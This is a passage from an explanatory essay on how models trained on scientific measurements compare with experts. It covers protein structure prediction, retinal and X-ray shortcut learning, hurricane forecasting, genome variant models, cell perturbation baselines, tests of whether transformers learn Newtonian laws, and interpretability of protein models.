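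CASP (2026) designed the latest round, CASP17, around such weaknesses, including antibodies, RNA and proteins that change shape. The results came out at the end of November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by 毛 and 杨 (2026) for China's Xinhua news agency. The team's program runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidates. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so a winning method for antibodies could still be wrong much of the time.

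### What came from the data

AlphaFold 2 learned what folded proteins look like from measured structures, and it used sequences as evidence about each new protein. When Jumper and colleagues removed one of two large databases of environmental sequences, the average score on the 2020 targets fell by less than one point. Removing both lowered the average by 6.1 points, though most proteins were hardly affected and a few lost more than 20. More sequences therefore matter mainly for proteins that would otherwise have very few known relatives.

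The training data was small by the standards of language models. The main training stage used about 10 million samples of up to 256 amino acids each, or about 2.6 billion positions counting repeats. This is less than a ten-thousandth of the 30 trillion tokens that LeCun assumes for a language model, although each sample also came with related sequences. This case therefore supports the claim that measurement data provides new information, but does little to support the claim that it provides more data than text.

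People designed the network, building in the triangles and making sure that turning a protein around wouldn't change how the network processed it. They also wrote the search tools, curated the databases and solved the training structures, which each reflect some human choices about how to fit atoms to the data. But they left much of the chemistry for the network to learn. The network builds hydrogen bonds, which help hold proteins together, without a hand-written formula for scoring them. A final step uses a conventional physics formula to tidy up the atoms, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

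Researchers thought that atomic accuracy would require physical simulation or something like it, so CASP added a category for refining predictions in 2008. In 2020 no refined prediction came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well frontier coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without them. Access to the measurements therefore makes a large difference, even for general-purpose systems trained on a great deal of writing about biology.

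### Checking predictions against the measurements

A structure in the Protein Data Bank is someone's interpretation of an experiment. Researchers use X-ray data to compute a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where a molecule's electrons are, and then fit atoms into it. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 high-quality maps computed without using the published structures. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Bending the predictions to remove large-scale distortions raised their average correlation only to 0.67.

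AlphaFold's confidence score is a useful warning but not a guarantee:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

By comparison, two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms differed by a median of 0.3 Å. AlphaFold also misplaced many side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone and that drugs often touch. Among amino acids with a confidence of at least 70, 7 percent had side chains that were clearly incompatible with the maps, compared with 2 percent between crystal forms. Amino acids that the published studies named, such as those important to a protein's function, were wrong just as often.

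These findings are compatible with the high scores in CASP because GDT_TS ignores side chains and gives full marks to anything within 1 Å. A prediction off by 0.9 Å everywhere would score 100. AlphaFold models only 36 percent of the amino acids in human proteins with very high confidence, compared with 73 percent of those in the proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the remaining human regions probably have no fixed shape to predict.

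### Few relatives, moving parts and mutations

AlphaFold handles unusual folds better than proteins with few known relatives. Jumper and colleagues found that its high accuracy extended to new folds, but dropped substantially when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 related sequences. Adding sequences beyond about 100 brought little benefit. In CASP16 the number of related sequences made only a minor difference, but this was a weak test because very few targets had so small an alignment. Protein size mattered more. Of the 21 targets for which no group scored 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

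Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, but most structures in the Protein Data Bank show only one shape. AlphaFold learned to predict the structure most likely to appear there, which isn't necessarily the one a protein takes at a given moment in a cell. When a method finds a second shape, it can be hard to tell whether it inferred the shape or copied it from a similar protein in the training data. The one accurate prediction of a new shape in CASP16 was for a protein that had distant relatives with known structures in a similar state.

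Mutations are difficult for a related reason. Changing one letter leaves the related sequences almost unchanged, so the model has much the same evidence for the mutant as for the normal protein. If the mutation makes the protein fall apart, laboratories are unlikely to have solved and deposited its structure, so the archive contains few examples of such proteins. AlphaFold is therefore likely to miss many mutations' effects on stability. It may still detect some changes of shape. In the 2022 contest, several groups correctly predicted a rearrangement, caused by a single mutation, that nobody had seen before.

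### Better than the predictors but not the experiments

AlphaFold could surpass expert predictors because it learned from measured structures instead of from experts' predictions. It could also use far more evidence than a person can. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions, and each pair may show a faint link across thousands of sequences. Lupas and colleagues wonder whether the problem was too hard for the human mind. It was probably too hard to solve by inspection, but people discovered that co-evolution between positions gives a clue to structure, and they built the network that made full use of it.

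CASP can't show that a model is more accurate than experiments, because it scores each prediction by how closely it matches an experimental result. A prediction that is right where the experiment is wrong loses points, and this seems to happen occasionally. For one protein in the 2020 contest, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. In 2024, predictions helped an assessor suggest possible improvements to three experimental structures. A model can correct such errors because different laboratories' mistakes partly cancel out, which is also why the chess model could outplay the players in its training data.

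Experiments can reveal things that neither a protein's sequence nor the Protein Data Bank would lead anyone to expect, such as how the protein bends around a new drug. For now, prediction mostly makes experiments faster. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many X-ray structures that researchers solved with AlphaFold's help, including some for which every starting model from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

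### Why few fields have such an archive

Building the Protein Data Bank took decades, and research on protein structure, including the data bank, cost many billions of dollars in public money. Every entry records where the atoms are in a form that a computer can compare. Biologists also had billions of related sequences, which other researchers had collected for other purposes, and CASP provided a trusted test on unpublished structures. Few fields have all of this together, though many have large archives.

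RNA molecules also fold, but deep learning methods similar to those used for proteins have predicted their structures no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of known structures. In 2024, the Protein Data Bank added only 116 structures consisting of RNA alone. RNA folding also depends on different interactions from protein folding, so the problem may be harder in itself.

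Some groups are now trying to build the missing archives. A British project called OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules in five years, almost three times as many structures as the Protein Data Bank held in 2021. Other researchers are seeking access to drug companies' private data. Even a complete archive would lack one advantage that proteins had, an evolutionary record. A newly synthesized drug has no relatives in other species to show which changes to it preserve its fit.

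## Where else do models read more from measurements than experts can?

Retinal photographs, X-rays and weather data all contain information that specialists can't extract or didn't know was there. A model can identify a patient's sex from a picture of the retina, and so far in 2026 Google DeepMind's weather model has forecast hurricane tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center. Models of DNA are mostly compared with other software, because no one can read a genome by eye. But in tests, large models were less accurate than simple addition at predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes.

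These cases vary in how impressive they are, depending on what data the model had, what it beat, whether experts could do the task at all, and whether the result held for hospitals, seasons or stretches of DNA outside the training data.

### Sex and heart risk from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for diabetic damage and other disease. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained a network on photographs of 284,335 patients from a British research study and an American eye-screening service. The network told men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors had not known that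 the photographs showed a patient's sex, so there was no expert performance to compare with the network's.

The network also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. It did less well at predicting who would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard risk calculator. The network had few cases to learn from, since only 631 people in the data had such an event in that time, whereas nearly everyone had a recorded sex. Heart attacks may also be harder to predict from an eye.

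The network predicted sex equally well for test patients from the British and American sources. But it had trained on other patients from both, so this doesn't show how well it would do on patients from elsewhere.

### Reading the hospital instead of the body

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained on chest X-rays could predict patients' self-reported race, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for Black patients. Radiologists can't do this, and no known feature in the images would let them. The work is better known from its 2022 journal version, by Gichoya and colleagues.

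A high score can mislead if the model has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the researchers wanted it to detect. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. The first has an intensive care unit, and 400 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 50 at the second. A model that recognizes the first hospital's scanner and ignores the lungs would get an AUC of 0.75 on the combined data, but would do no better than guessing within either hospital.

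The usual way to detect a shortcut is to test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data. The chest X-ray networks passed, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 when Banerjee and colleagues trained them on one of three collections and tested them on another. The AUC of a chest CT network fell from 0.96 on its own collection to 0.87 and 0.90 on two others, so some of what it had learned was specific to that collection.

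This test misses shortcuts that hospitals share. If both hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, a model that spots portable machines will look accurate at both. Researchers therefore also test suspected shortcuts directly:

- **Predict from the suspect alone.** Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.55, and the patients' diseases with 0.57 to 0.61. Neither could explain the networks' scores.
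- **Take the suspect out of the image.** After the researchers removed information about bone density, the AUC was still 0.94 to 0.96. The networks also worked on cropped and noisy images.

Such checks cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Banerjee and colleagues ruled out the obvious ones but did not find out what the networks had detected.

A network can also use race as a shortcut in diagnosis. The researchers took a network trained to find disease, froze it, and trained a small classifier on its internal output. The classifier predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the network used race to make diagnoses. But if doctors had underdiagnosed Black patients in the training data, a network could copy the pattern, and a radiologist checking its diagnosis against the same X-ray would have no way to notice.

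### One night of sleep

More recent medical models predict outcomes that doctors don't usually try to predict from the same recordings. In a sleep laboratory, sensors record a patient's brain waves, breathing and heart rhythm through the night. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* (2026) reports that clinicians often reduce these recordings to one number, the rate at which breathing stops or becomes shallow, and that this rate is a weak predictor of the patient's future health.

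*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (2026) presents SleepFM, a model trained on 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. From a single night's recording, it predicted 130 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index, which resembles AUC but accounts for timing, is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one ranked at higher risk develops the condition first. SleepFM scored 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause, 0.81 for heart attack and 0.80 for heart failure.

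Old people die sooner than young ones and sleep differently, so a model could rank many pairs correctly just by estimating age from the recording. Only the improvement over a prediction from age, sex and weight counts as new information from the night's sleep.

SleepFM also did well on data from a large heart study left out of its pretraining, which is better evidence than a test on data from the clinics used in pretraining. It was only competitive with specialized software at sorting sleep into stages, which technicians do by eye. Technicians also supply the answers for that task, so a model can at best match them, as with radiologists' labels.

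### Stepping the atmosphere forward

Weather forecasters and their software were already very good. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement and heat of the air. A learned model instead predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the last few, much as a language model predicts the next token.

DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe, represents the atmosphere as 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights. It has a value for each of them at every point on a worldwide grid, with points about 28 kilometers apart. That makes about a million points and 87 million numbers. A forecast then takes three steps:

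1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago. It needs both because a single state doesn't show how the weather is changing.
2. It predicts the state six hours from now.
3. It treats that prediction as the current state and repeats the process, 60 times for a 15-day forecast.

Small errors grow quickly in the atmosphere, so forecasters want many possible futures instead of one. A model trained on squared error would blur them together, like the two gray balls in the peg example. WeatherNext Cyclones avoids this with a different measure of error, the continuous ranked probability score:

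CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model, and E is the average over many forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach 60 or 120 knots. A model that always forecasts 90 misses by 30 either way and scores 30. A model that forecasts 60 half the time and 120 the other half also misses by 30 on average, but the second term subtracts 15 for the spread between its forecasts, so it scores 15. Lower scores are better, so training favors the model that forecasts both possibilities.

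This score is calculated separately for each place, so it doesn't penalize a forecast with half a storm in one place and half in another. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using random numbers to alter the network itself, rather than adding separate noise to each point on the map. Each altered network produces one forecast for the whole globe, so the parts of a storm tend to stay together.

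The model learned from a record of the global atmosphere of about 20 terabytes, which depends partly on physics-based models, and a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones that takes up only about ten megabytes, a two-millionth as much. The global record understates the strongest winds because its grid is too coarse to show them. The cyclone database supplies the missing wind speeds, along with the storms' positions and sizes, as experts worked them out afterward. Adding it also improved long-range forecasts of where storms would go by the equivalent of about six hours.

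### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Alet and colleagues tested the model on cyclones from 2023 to 2025. For each year they retrained it on data up to the previous December, so none of the test storms were in its training data. Its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 230 kilometers, compared with 370 for the leading conventional system, run by the European weather center ECMWF. It also predicted wind speed better than HAFS, an American model built specifically for hurricanes, most clearly in the first three days. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

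The wind result surprised scientists. Meteorologists had thought accurate forecasts of a storm's strength needed a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it take place around the storm's core. DeepMind's model uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models do. A smaller version, with grid points 111 kilometers apart, also performs well, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question why this works. The coarse data evidently held more information about wind strength than experts had realized, much as retinal photographs held more information about a person's sex.

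Learned weather models don't always have this skill. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) writes that ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but a simple historical average would have predicted wind speed better. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, by ECMWF researchers Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), describes underestimated storm strength as a persistent problem for AI models. Their correction cut the error to a third of its original size in a test on the 2025 storms.

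DeepMind's model has also predicted storm tracks better than human forecasters. Lowry reports that in the 2026 season up to September 6, its track errors were smaller than those of the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. The two were about level on wind speed. The center's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts while making their own, and their track errors would have been smaller, on average, if they had copied the model's tracks.

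But the official forecast has to be stable as well as accurate. A model may shift a storm's predicted path a long way every six hours, and a county can't keep ordering and canceling evacuations. So forecasters move their track gradually, and Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but at first its track shifted far more than the official one.

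The center began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its combined forecasts in 2026. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models best capture a given storm. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure, which the model doesn't do. DeepMind's model did well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that it pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana.

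Physics-based models are still useful. Alet and colleagues calculated that adding their model to the center's usual blend of others would have cut track errors by 28 percent on average, but wind errors by only 6 percent. At long range, the existing blend predicted wind speed better than DeepMind's model alone. Combining the two helps because the blend and DeepMind's model tend to make different mistakes.

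### What one changed letter does

Every person's DNA differs from other people's at millions of places, and doctors want to know which differences cause disease. More than 98 percent of known variants lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Many of these have no effect, while others change how active a gene is, and an expert can't tell which are which from the DNA sequence alone.

AlphaGenome, also from DeepMind, learned from laboratory measurements of what DNA does in cells. It takes a sequence of a million DNA letters and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements across it, such as how active each gene is in the liver or how tightly the DNA is packed. To judge a variant, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the changed letter and compare the predictions.

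Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, first tested versions of the model on parts of the genome they had kept out of its training. AlphaGenome beat the best rival software on 22 of these 24 tests. It also matched or beat the best rival on 25 of 26 tests of predicting what variants do. One of these involved predicting whether a variant makes a gene more or less active. With the cutoff set so that 90 percent of predictions were right, AlphaGenome made predictions for 41 percent of the variants, compared with 19 percent for Borzoi, the strongest earlier model.

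It is much worse at predicting how large the effect is. Across 17,675 cases, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50 (1 would be a perfect match). For size alone, ignoring direction, the correlation was 0.10. The model also underestimates the influence of DNA very far from a gene.

Evo 2 learned from sequences alone. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. It scores a variant by how much less probable the change makes the sequence:

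score = log p(changed sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A very negative score means that the changed sequence looks unlike those that have survived evolution, which suggests that the change is harmful. Evo 2 can score variants in any gene without being trained on examples of harmful ones, and its developers report accurate predictions for variants in genes including BRCA1, which is linked to breast cancer.

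Models trained for a narrower job can still do better than more general ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) compared several programs on 39 variants of ACVRL1, a gene whose faults can cause a bleeding disorder. A seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had an AUC of 0.71 at separating harmful from harmless variants. AlphaMissense, which specializes in changes to proteins, had 0.94, and CADD, an older program, had 0.85. This is a small test of one gene, but there is broader evidence. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (2026) notes that standard DNA language models still perform worse than much simpler methods on some tasks, especially for human DNA. Those methods compare the same position across related species. If nearly every mammal has the same letter there, natural selection has probably removed the animals in which it changed.

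### Losing to addition

Laboratories can measure how active thousands of genes are in a single cell. Several groups have trained large models on such data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting what happens when someone turns a gene up or down. Reliable predictions would save many experiments. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven models with very simple alternatives.

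In one dataset, biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rival method never saw any pairs and just added the separate effects:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

where y is the activity of some other gene, on a logarithmic scale. If that activity is normally 5, rises to 7 when A is turned up and to 6 when B is, the formula predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 for both together. All the models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

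Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict their joint effect when the genes interact. A model that captured how cells work should do best on these interactions. The dataset had 5,035 of them among 124,000 measurements, but no model was better at finding them than a baseline that assumed the cell wouldn't change. Some models made nearly the same predictions regardless of which genes the biologists had altered.

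The models did no better on genes that were never altered in their training data. None consistently beat simply predicting the average response of the cells in that data. The only method that consistently outperformed the others was a simple linear model trained on similar experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on unaltered cells helped only slightly. The experiments resemble interaction data because they pair a change made to a cell with its result, and they improved these predictions more than a far larger collection of passive measurements did.

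Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But *Systema* (2025) tested three established models on ten datasets and also found that simple averages performed about as well. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how an unfamiliar group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

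The dispute isn't over, partly because biologists don't agree on how to score a prediction. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) reports that the large models do better on some newer measures, and describes the question as open. Hurricane forecasters agree to score a predicted track by its distance from the storm's actual position. They also find out within days which forecast was right, whereas a prediction about a cell stays untested until somebody runs the experiment.

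The cell models also had far fewer examples of what they were supposed to predict than the weather model did. They had seen millions of cells, but in the first test they trained on only 162 kinds of change, while the 19,264 genes in that dataset could form about 186 million pairs. Each year of weather provides 1,460 six-hour steps, and each step is a complete example of the weather model's task. The retinal study had a similar gap between its own tasks. Its model predicted sex almost perfectly after training on hundreds of thousands of patients, but with only 631 cardiovascular events to learn from, it predicted those no better than a risk calculator.

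## Do models trained on measurements learn the laws behind them?

A weather model can forecast a hurricane's track better than specialists do, but nobody knows what it has learned about hurricanes. It might have learned general laws of moving air, or many local rules that work for storms like those in its training data. General laws are more useful because scientists can use them to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data.

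Researchers often test this with planetary orbits, where people found both a good description and a law. In 1601 Johannes Kepler gained access to the best tables of planetary positions of the time, compiled by Tycho Brahe. According to *AI Feynman* (2019), Kepler spent four years and about 40 failed attempts on the data for Mars before discovering that its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a force:

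F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For Mars, Newton's law gives nearly the same positions as Kepler's ellipse. But it also applies to tides and falling apples, about which the ellipse is no help.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, can also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of each star and its planets every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that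 the planets stood still.

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that people know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well, but not whether it has understood. The team therefore tested how the model generalizes from a few examples of a new quantity. In Newton's mechanics, an orbit's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented 100 quantities that were simple functions of the state, trained a separate copy of the model on 100 examples of each, and applied the copies to other orbits. A model that had organized its knowledge around the state would give similar answers for planets in nearly the same state. This model gave different answers for very similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

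The researchers then adapted the model to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was

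F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and three of the five didn't include the distance at all. A simple method that knew the true states, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases, led the same program to Newton's law in all five samples.

The five strange formulas probably don't describe what the model computes. The program that produced them could use only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines, so it was likely to return something odd if the model's predictions followed no simple rule. The result still shows that the model hadn't learned Newton's law.

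The task was possible because the researchers supplied the true force at two points in each test system. The paths alone would not have been enough, since a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier star, and the force depends on the planet's mass. The researchers got another wrong formula when they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably.

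An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues took models trained on lists of moves to predict the next move, and adapted them to predict the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had learned just enough about the board from predicting the next move to identify the legal moves.

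The team also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor, although their training text must have stated Newton's law many times. These models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can know a law without recognizing where it applies.

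### Building in what Newton knew

*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, attributes part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. At the start of training, neighboring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, and its internal map showed a circular orbit as four blurry clouds. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a force that depends on them.

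The bins also hide the force more directly. Each is about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. The Sun's pull shifts Earth's next weekly position about 0.0145 AU, or roughly one bin, from where it would be if Earth continued in a straight line through its last two. For Jupiter, the shift is only a twenty-seventh of a bin. Three weekly positions therefore give almost no information about the pull on Jupiter, and a model has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit. The six-month sequences show Jupiter's pull clearly, but they made up only half the data.

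Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with exact coordinates. They also added small random errors to the positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. Without these errors, the planets in its predictions often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then varied how many positions the model could see, and tested whether a simple linear formula could read the force or the shape of the ellipse from the model's internal activity. The table gives the approximate R² of these readings.

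| | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (Newton) | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | Higher | Lower |

The Newtonian model predicted orbits less accurately than the Keplerian one, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out errors. Training that rewards only accurate orbits would therefore favor Kepler's description over Newton's law.

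The researchers also had to build in a good deal of what Newton knew. They chose two positions because two are enough to give a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's mechanics needs when the star's mass is fixed. Every star in their data had the same mass and stayed in the same place, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass. It may also be less impressive than it looks that the force was readable. Over a short time step Δt, the horizontal part of a planet's acceleration is approximately

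(x_next − 2x_now + x_before)/Δt²

so a model that holds two positions and predicts the third has nearly everything it needs to get the force by adding and subtracting. This doesn't show that it could use the force for anything else.

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a model can represent the world well without Newton's laws. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing any equations, and many different internal models can work equally well for a single task. He suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) offers some support. In experiments with a map of cities, training on several tasks made different models' internal maps more alike.

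Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to the harder test of adapting a model to predict forces. Their best version used positions measured relative to the star and learned to predict how its internal description of a planet changes from one moment to the next. After adaptation with 25 known forces per orbit, its predicted directions scored an average of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is exactly right, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary model. A score of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. The correct direction is always toward the star, so even this model was still far from learning a law.

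Supplying physics directly helped more with orbits. When Christou and colleagues also trained the model to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its average squared error in predicting positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 across five training runs. But a researcher has to know that angular momentum matters before adding it.

### A lamp in an earthquake

Video models have done better with pendulums. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video generators using 5,206 simulated clips of hanging lamps during earthquakes. They used ordinary noise-removal training, with no term that rewarded correct physics. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

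T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. Going from 10 to 60 degrees lengthens the swing by about 7 percent. Wide swings were rare in the training clips, so the effect accounted for less than 1 percent of the squared movement. Five of the six models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swing. Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only one model did so with any consistency, and in two others the lamp just hung there.

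Accuracy on familiar clips was a poor predictor of how well the models would handle unfamiliar ones. Two models trained from scratch had about half the error of the best adapted generator, and they also learned the longer swing. But they merged three lamps into one, because every training clip had a single lamp in the middle.

Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion in new videos obeys it. That is a looser standard than Vafa and colleagues used, since Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models could recover the force on the rod. The models might well have failed that test. In an example from *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026), two models detected when contact occurred, but neither recovered the amount of force. The paper then tested 13 models against force measurements recorded alongside real video. Size didn't explain the differences between them, since world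 models with up to 14 billion parameters did worse than a V-JEPA encoder with one billion.

### Searching for the formula

Symbolic regression aims at laws directly by searching for a short formula that fits the data. In the classic method, which *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes, a program writes many random formulas and keeps those that fit best. It then combines parts of them, makes random changes, and repeats the process. Suppose it has the distances of four planets from the Sun (R, with Earth's as 1) and the lengths of their years (T, in Earth years):

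| Planet | R | T | Try T = R² | Try T = R√R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 2.32 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 27.1 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 91.0 | 29.47 |

T = R makes the outer planets' years too short, and T = R² makes them too long. T = R√R fits all four, and squaring both sides gives T² = R³, Kepler's third law.

A longer formula can fit even better and still be wrong. A cubic polynomial has four adjustable numbers, so it can match all four planets exactly. But for Uranus, at a distance of 19.19, it predicts a year of about 70 Earth years, while Kepler's law gives the correct 84. These programs therefore penalize length as well as error.

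Newton's inverse-square law can be derived by combining Kepler's third law with the formula for acceleration in circular motion. A planet that circles the Sun at distance R in time T accelerates toward it at 4π²R/T². By Kepler's law, T² equals kR³, where k is a constant, so the acceleration is 4π²/(kR²) and the pull weakens with the square of the distance. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a program that finds the two formulas separately and then combines them in this way. But the researchers already knew which steps would lead to the answer. Newton also had to show that the same force holds the Moon in orbit and makes things fall on Earth.

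Symbolic regression also depends on people to choose the quantities. Brahe's tables listed angles in the sky, not distances from the Sun. According to *Symbolic Foundation Regressor on Complex Networks* (2025), earlier programs pretrained on example formulas performed much worse with more than three variables. The same paper cites a system that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of solar system data by combining symbolic regression with a neural network, but Vafa and colleagues point out that its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) reported no known case in which symbolic regression had discovered a new physical law.

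### Reading a protein model from the inside

Biologists rarely have a few well-chosen variables to work with, so researchers examine what a trained model has learned. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a protein language model that represents each amino acid with 2,560 numbers, each of which mixes several biological meanings. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts these numbers into 16,384 features, only 64 of which are active at once. A feature that is active only where proteins bind a certain molecule, for example, is much easier to interpret than a number that mixes several meanings.

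A team of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in words. The descriptions included 3,096 structural patterns, 2,984 binding sites and 1,189 features related to catalysis. Biologists already have names for all of these, so the counts don't show how many features represent something new. The descriptions may also be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites one that ties a feature to one end of a protein, although the feature is also active at the other end.

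Most features that researchers have reported in detail match known biology. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, 2025) used such features to recover known influences on how well proteins withstand heat and where they end up in a cell. Features with no known function yielded only hypotheses. The DNA model Evo 2 has a feature for viral DNA that has inserted itself into bacterial genomes, which biologists also already knew about. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on more genomes and found that it worked cleanly in some but was noisy in others.

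Some laboratory evidence suggests that the features track real functions. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared them with measurements of how well mutated proteins still worked. The more positions at which a mutation weakened a feature, the more function the protein had lost. But the researchers had chosen features that matched functions biologists already knew about.

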